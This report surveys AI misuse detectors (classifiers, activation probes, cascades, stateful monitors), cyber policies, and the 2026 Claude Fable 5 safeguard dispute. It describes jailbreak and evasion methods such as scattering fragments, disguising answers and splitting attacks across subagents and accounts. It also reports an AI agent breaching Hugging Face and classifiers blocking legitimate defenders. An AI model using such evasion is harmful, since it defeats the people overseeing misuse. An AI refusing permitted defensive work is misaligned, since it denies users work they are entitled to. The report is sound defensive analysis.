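To stop an agent partway through an attack, a provider has to judge each request before the model finishes answering it. Attackers often get past refusal training, so providers also run separate detectors on the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic screens Claude's traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects cyberattacks in requests to its Gemini models. Anthropic's paper covers a more complete system, but all its results concern weapons, so its error rates may not carry over to hacking.

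### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that sets out what is allowed and forbidden in one field. Language models use it to write many example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains a classifier on them to tell the two apart.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper on the method, used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The pair increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Later testing found that an attacker could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or could have the model disguise its answer in terms that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt.

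Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. The gap between the two disguises worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together, replaced the earlier pair of classifiers. It first checks the prompt alone, then scores the answer alongside the prompt every few tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes. This makes a coded answer easier to recognise, because the prompt contains the request for the code. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often as with the earlier pair, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

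### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to produce its answer, so a probe adds very little work. Anthropic's probe gives each token a score:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, taken from every layer of the model. The list *w* holds one learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds *b*. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns that total into a probability of harm. Totals of −4, 0 and 4 give probabilities of 2%, 50% and 98%.

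Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If a harmful and a harmless conversation open with the same polite paragraph, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tokens where the probe was already predicting harm, so that it could score the opening as safe without penalty. They also averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering the probe.

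On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe let roughly 1.4% succeed, nearly matching a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is one reason not to let it block requests by itself.

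### A cheap check first, a stronger one when needed

Anthropic's final system is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

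Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a safeguard across a whole class of forbidden requests. The testers had eight target questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious holes found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
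|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the old pair of classifiers in this comparison also added 23%.

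The evidence on robustness is thinner because the counts are small. The testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old pair's rate. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of their attacks got it to answer all eight questions. No attack in the paid programme did so against the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme later succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools.

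### Results for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues had a harder problem, because requests for help with attacks closely resemble requests for help with defence, and both resemble ordinary programming. They tested their detectors on prompts and conversations, some from real traffic and some written for the tests. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

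| Test | Error counted | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed attack | 3.0% | 6.1% |
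| Conversations that build up to an attack | Missed attack | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed attack | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised as stories | Missed attack | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did about as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed two in five of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

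They also built a cascade with two thresholds instead of Anthropic's one. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the language model only if the score is in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The results also depend on the weighting, which counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A provider more worried about attacks would choose different thresholds.

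Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. The paper's versions check only the model's input and can't stop an answer partway through. The tests also didn't include working agents, which produce long chains of commands and results.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on that kind of material, which Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. The probe updates a running summary of the session with every token, so each score reflects what came earlier. The team split more than 52,000 conversations, mostly agent sessions, into over a million pieces, each with its own label, so the probe could learn that a refusal is harmless even when the request before it was harmful.

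The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model used as a classifier. At that setting, the probe also flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, many of which involved security work, and 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced a busy server's output by 0.6%, while running it on the same processor as the model reduced output by 4.8%.

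These figures are the most relevant to coding agents, though they probably overstate the probe's performance slightly. A language model wrote the labels, and the test excluded pieces on which its reasoning reached no clear verdict, which removed some of the hardest cases. The team also replayed successful attacks recorded by the security firm Gray Swan. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacking program had never been run against the probe, so it had no chance to find ways around it.

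### Where cyber policies draw the line

What a detector blocks depends on the company's policy, and these policies differ. Reflection AI's policy treats dual-use work such as penetration testing as harmful only if its purpose is malicious. Anthropic sets the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block high-risk dual-use work whatever purpose the user gives. Reflection AI's approach blocks fewer honest testers, but it makes it easier for attackers to get through by lying convincingly about their purpose.

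| Anthropic's category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
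| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Work is prohibited when it helps attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. Only some vulnerability searches count as dual-use. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but to refuse to search for the very difficult ones that usually only top experts discover. This limit will presumably shift as competing models improve.

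Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A classifier that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some that a jailbreak has made look slightly more innocent. Blocking doubtful requests as well may catch these. Fable 5 has a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. After a dispute over a reported bypass in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms in routine coding.

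When a cyber request to a Fable model is blocked, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and a notice tells the user about the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a block pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own programs to Claude have to set up the switch themselves, or the answer stops.

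The newer Opus models, which are less capable than Fable, have looser rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says they may scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests for exploits, penetration tests or scans of compiled programs can fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also considers how trustworthy an account appears.

Opus 4.8 has its own filters. The July 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* blocked prohibited and high-risk work by default, and only the high-risk block could be lifted for approved defenders. So if someone asks Fable for ransomware, Fable's classifier should block the request, and then Opus 4.8's filters should block it again. If a programmer's harmless question about a server log trips Fable's classifier, the programmer should still get an answer from Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

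### Why most alarms are false

A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless use it flags. The chance that an alarm is real depends on both rates and on how common attacks are.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

- It catches 80 of the 100 attacks.
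- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 sessions, or about 1,000.
- The chance that an alarm is real is 80 / (80 + 1,000), or about 7%.

More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be real. Published detectors for cyber misuse have much higher rates. Alfano and colleagues measured 0.56% on ordinary coding sessions, which would produce about 5,600 false alarms per million sessions.

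A second stage helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a stronger classifier reviewed the 1,080 alarms, cleared 95% of the false ones and kept 90% of the real ones, 50 false alarms and 72 real ones would remain. It would clear far fewer false alarms if both stages made the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which supports pairing a probe with a text classifier.

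Because so few alarms are real, a provider is also limited in what it can reasonably do about each one. If it banned every flagged account in the example, it would ban more than twelve innocent customers for each attacker. Switching to a weaker model does much less harm when the alarm is false, and a human can investigate the cases that seem worst.

False alarms affect some customers more than others. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. The average false-alarm rate can therefore be low even when the rate is high for people who defend computers for a living.

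### Defenders who were blocked

Security researchers complained about Fable 5's guardrails as soon as Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*. Another researcher wrote on X that asking for a code review was enough to trigger a block.

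Fable's classifiers also disrupted work outside security. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute of the Gates Foundation. Nearly every session on Famulare's account switched to the weaker model on the first turn, including one where the only input was "hello!". The bug report doesn't show which classifier was responsible, but it may have been the one for biology.

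Individual complaints can't show how common the problem was. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's own figure that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch for any reason. That upper limit is 100 times the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rates aren't directly comparable because a session contains many queries and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. The high refusal rates for safe requests in Saebo and colleagues' tests better indicate the burden on security work.

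Anthropic did not dispute that it was blocking legitimate work. Its developer account posted that the company was tuning the cyber and biology classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, and told users how to report mistakes, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic later wrote that it had expected the false alarms to frustrate people and had accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The problem continued into the autumn. Cybersecurity was not among the categories Anthropic listed as having the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now exempt some verified professionals from part of the blocking.

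Blocking a request does the most harm when a defender urgently needs help. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SANS, a security training organisation, traces the break-in to a hacking test that OpenAI was running on two of its own models with reduced refusals. Hugging Face's staff gave the logs to leading commercial models to work out what the agent had done, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

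The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", while its own investigators had to follow one.

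Hugging Face didn't name the providers, so the case can't be blamed on any one company's policy. Anthropic lists responding to a break-in as a benign use, so a block of this kind would be an error under its own rules. This error will be hard to avoid with a text or activation detector, because the responder submits material from a real attack. Hugging Face had an alternative ready within hours, but a hospital without staff who can run a large model on its own hardware would not.

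### Long sessions and harmless pieces

A coding agent's session can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them file contents and command output. A harmful instruction may take up only a few lines, and a detector that averages over all the tokens will miss it. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token attack request contributes about 0.01% of the average.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attack requests surrounded by large amounts of source code. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these requests, compared with 14% of short ones. Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents these misses, but any one of a million tokens can then set off a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses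 the highest average, which reduced missed attacks to 3.0% and false alarms to 1.2%.

That design lets a probe train on short examples and still work on long ones, which matters because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. But Alfano and colleagues found that both probes and language models got worse at detection as more text came before the piece under test. Few of their sessions were longer than 128,000 tokens, and the long and short sessions also differed in content, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

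Tool output alone can also trigger alarms. Anthropic's checks on Fable and the newer Opus models cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. An analyst who asks an agent to summarise a folder can be blocked because the folder contains an intruder's script. If the analyst switches back to the stronger model, the script may cause another block because it is still in the conversation.

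Splitting an attack into harmless pieces defeats these detectors for a different reason. The DecompBench tests showed that a piece seen alone contains almost nothing for a classifier to detect. An exchange classifier can connect pieces within one conversation, and Reflection AI's probe can carry its summary from one turn to the next, but both start again when the attacker opens a new session. Even within one conversation, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed attacks that built up over several turns about three times as often as attacks made in one short request.

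A cascade doesn't help here. In Anthropic's design, the stronger classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags. Even if it ran on a harmless-looking subtask, it would have no more evidence of a crime than the probe had.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is expanding its cyber classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most common among high-risk attackers. The company is also developing ways to detect patterns in how agents work, such as a model choosing its own next target or carrying out a long chain of steps without a person involved. If an attacker spreads such a chain over several sessions, a detector must combine evidence from all of them to recognise it.

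## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Officials said Anthropic would not fix a dangerous flaw, while Anthropic said the bypass was minor and gave attackers nothing new. Since every safeguard lets some attacks through, the two sides were in effect arguing about how serious a bypass must be before a safeguard counts as having failed.

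### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release. The model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks by itself. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 US technology and financial firms through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and then to about 40 more software companies. These firms could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws.

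Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. It doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, and by June it believed the safeguards were strong enough. It launched the new model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to approved organisations.

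The safeguards had to restrain a strong ability to write exploits. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 succeeded in writing exploits for known flaws in Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In a similar test on part of Chrome, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make them so slow and costly that it could stop attackers before they used one at scale. To help with this, it required that all traffic on these models, including business customers', be stored for 30 days. In the system card, it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

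### What the testers found before the launch

Anthropic gave testers tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a computer. It chose tasks that its older Opus models could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. It also ran its own tests, set up two bug bounties with Gray Swan, and brought in the outside testers Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, along with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

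| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
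| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed none of the tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |

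At launch, Anthropic stressed that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Participants spent most of that time attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable but a different probe. Attempts averaged about 36 seconds, so many must have been quick tries. Anthropic acknowledges that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which help a real attacker.

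The UK institute's result is more informative because its specialists attacked the final version of Fable's safeguards. Within hours, they found a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they could not get it to complete a long attack reliably and were still working on this when Fable came out. The institute warned against using these times to measure how robust the safeguards were, since its staff were also adapting their methods to long agent sessions.

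Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none of the requests. A safeguard can therefore block all the known jailbreaks in a test and still fail within hours against specialists who develop a new one.

Anthropic's automated attacker could break a task into smaller pieces and rewind whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable, which suggests that the new classifiers can catch some split attacks. However, the tasks all involved hacking, so even their pieces were likely to look suspicious, unlike the pieces in DecompBench.

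### Amazon's warning and the government's order

Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the release and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's.

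Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning to raise concerns. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if its warning damaged the company.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

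Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model. He considers the legal authority plausible, but notes that these rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. One possible argument for applying them is that the dangerous answers a model gives are controlled technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, however, the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and didn't mention individual answers.

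### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the hole

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

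A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the source says the first call included no details of the problem, only the demand to withdraw Fable. The two sides also disagreed about where Amodei was. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. The source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

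Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the argument, and the claims may conflict less than they seem to. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes calls in which Amodei defended the safeguards and argued that this specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad jailbreak. Officials who wanted immediate action could easily have heard that as a refusal. Anthropic also had little chance of training and testing a better classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was probably the only way to meet the deadline.

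The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. News reports suggested this was SK Telecom, a South Korean company, which denied any link with China. Herrera and Nolan quote a source close to Anthropic who said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

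According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. But The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. If some officials already wanted controls, the severity of the order is weak evidence of how serious the bypass was.

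Relations were also bad because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

### What the bypass recovered

Anthropic based its public case on a comparison with weaker models. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

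By June 30, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's evidence in more detail. It then reported that three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them, a fact its first statement had left out. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

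Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had got the kind of help that all models need to give defenders. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, but it gave no example of what Fable had done, and Anthropic's tests contradict the claim.

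The two sides judged the seriousness of the flaw by different standards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a flaw in Fable's safeguards is serious because of how capable the underlying model is, even if the first people to exploit it obtain little of value. Anthropic considered what the researchers had obtained and whether an attacker could get it elsewhere.

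Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have found harder flaws in other software. Ruling that out would require testing the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

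### When a jailbreak counts as a failure

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only the probably harmless requests in Fable's safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous ability. A universal jailbreak is the most serious, because an attacker can use it at every step of a break-in instead of finding a new one each time.

As of June 30, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable minor. That seems reasonable for the vulnerabilities, because the company's own categories treat finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But the same categories treat exploit development as high-risk, so the exploit code looks like something the classifiers should have caught, even though it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model.

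AI companies had no agreed way to rate such a miss. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
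- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to block it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however broad or easy it is. Amazon's bypass would presumably get a 0 if its reported results were all it could produce.

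Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Comparing what a jailbreak enables with what existing tools can do makes sense when a company has to decide which jailbreak to fix first. Blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects few people and inconveniences defenders. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration, so attackers had powerful alternatives to Fable.

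The same rule is less suitable for judging the danger to the public. A jailbreak of Fable would be rated less severe whenever a competitor released a similar model with weaker safeguards, even though attackers would then be better equipped. If every developer used this rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

The effort needed to develop a jailbreak is also only a temporary protection. A jailbreak that specialists spent months developing and kept confidential would get the lowest score for discoverability. If someone published it, an amateur could use it the same day, and the score would have to rise. The scale therefore separates how hard a technique is to obtain from how hard it is to use. The UK institute's jailbreak took skill to develop, but its danger to the public would depend largely on whether criminals could obtain it.

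### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

The main technical change was the additional classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both sets, including the one Amazon had bypassed, were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

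Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It opened a reporting programme for outside researchers on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. These measures make it less likely that a cabinet secretary will hear about a future bypass before the company and the government have agreed on what it means.

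Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards in defenders' favour. It says Fable 5.1, the next version, still blocks risky dual-use requests but lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The company evidently decided that blocking this work hindered defenders more than it hindered attackers.

Outside testing before release has narrowed in one respect. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the UK institute had not received Anthropic's newest model before launch. Testers can still find flaws after launch, but the public is already using the model by then. In 2025, Anthropic described how American and British government testers found a universal jailbreak in its earlier safeguards, which led it to redesign them instead of patching that one flaw.

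### No known attacks through Fable

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos-class models. The attackers it described had all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The report's only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one.

This would be expected if the safeguards worked, but there are other explanations. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable for only about two months of that time. Attackers may also have had little need for it. The amateur who breached 14 companies used models at least a generation behind the best available.

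The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the finding harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say whether a request that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then handled would count as misuse of Fable, Opus or both.

Anthropic can also report only what it detects, and its investigators may miss a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers. It stores all Fable traffic for 30 days, which helps its investigators search for attacks that the classifiers missed. But it deletes almost all of this data afterwards, and some campaigns, such as GTG-2002's, have reportedly lasted longer than 30 days.

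The finding is stronger evidence against large, noisy campaigns. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's investigators caught several attackers who had used its weaker models against dozens of organisations. To escape detection, anyone running a similar campaign through Fable would have had to hide it better than those attackers did.

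## Monitoring that connects sessions and accounts

Anthropic's investigators needed ten days to determine the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign, which the attackers had spread over many accounts. A stateful monitor keeps records of earlier sessions and combines evidence across them to try to link related activity automatically while an attack is still under way. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind and a distributed attack to test it on.

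### An attack that no single account reveals

In their attack, an orchestrator received a complete hacking task and gave small parts of it to subagents. The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and the subagents ran the stronger GPT-5.2. Each subagent started with an empty conversation, as if it belonged to a new account, and received a narrow job that looked like ordinary engineering. A database stored the answers so the orchestrator could combine them.

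The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions. Working alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard problems. With ten subagents, it solved 36.7% when it disguised the purpose of the jobs and 40.0% when it didn't, so the disguise lowered its success rate only slightly. The rate was 23.3% with three subagents and 20.0% with twenty, so adding more did not always help.

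GLM-5, another open-weight model and a better orchestrator, solved 90% of the tasks both alone and with disguised subagents. For tasks of this difficulty, an attacker who can run a model that good does not need to send disguised work to someone else's service.

Brown and colleagues then measured how often an ordinary monitor would notice the attack. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which read one agent's conversation at a time and judged whether it was a hacking task or a software task. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly all the attacks split within one session, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. On average, it caught the single-session attacks while they were still gaining access, whereas the distributed ones could carry out nearly the whole exploit before being caught.

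GPT-4.1 mini is small and fairly old, so a newer model might catch more, but the DecompBench tests showed that an isolated piece gives a classifier little information.

### How the stateful monitor works

The monitor handles each new request in five steps.

1. Score: a standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and rates how suspicious it looks, from 0 to 1.
2. Embed: another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
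3. Match: the system looks for the nearest cluster, a group of earlier sessions with related content.
4. Store: it adds the conversation and its score to that cluster's records and removes duplicates.
5. Escalate: if the request or the cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious related sessions together and decides whether to allow the request.

For the matching step, let *e*ₜ be the embedding of the new request and *c*ⱼ the centre of cluster *j*. The system chooses

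nearest cluster = arg maxⱼ (*e*ₜ · *c*ⱼ),

which means the cluster with the largest value of *e*ₜ · *c*ⱼ. To get this value, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The more alike the texts are, the larger the value. If even the largest value is below a fixed limit, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, and the centre moves to take account of it.

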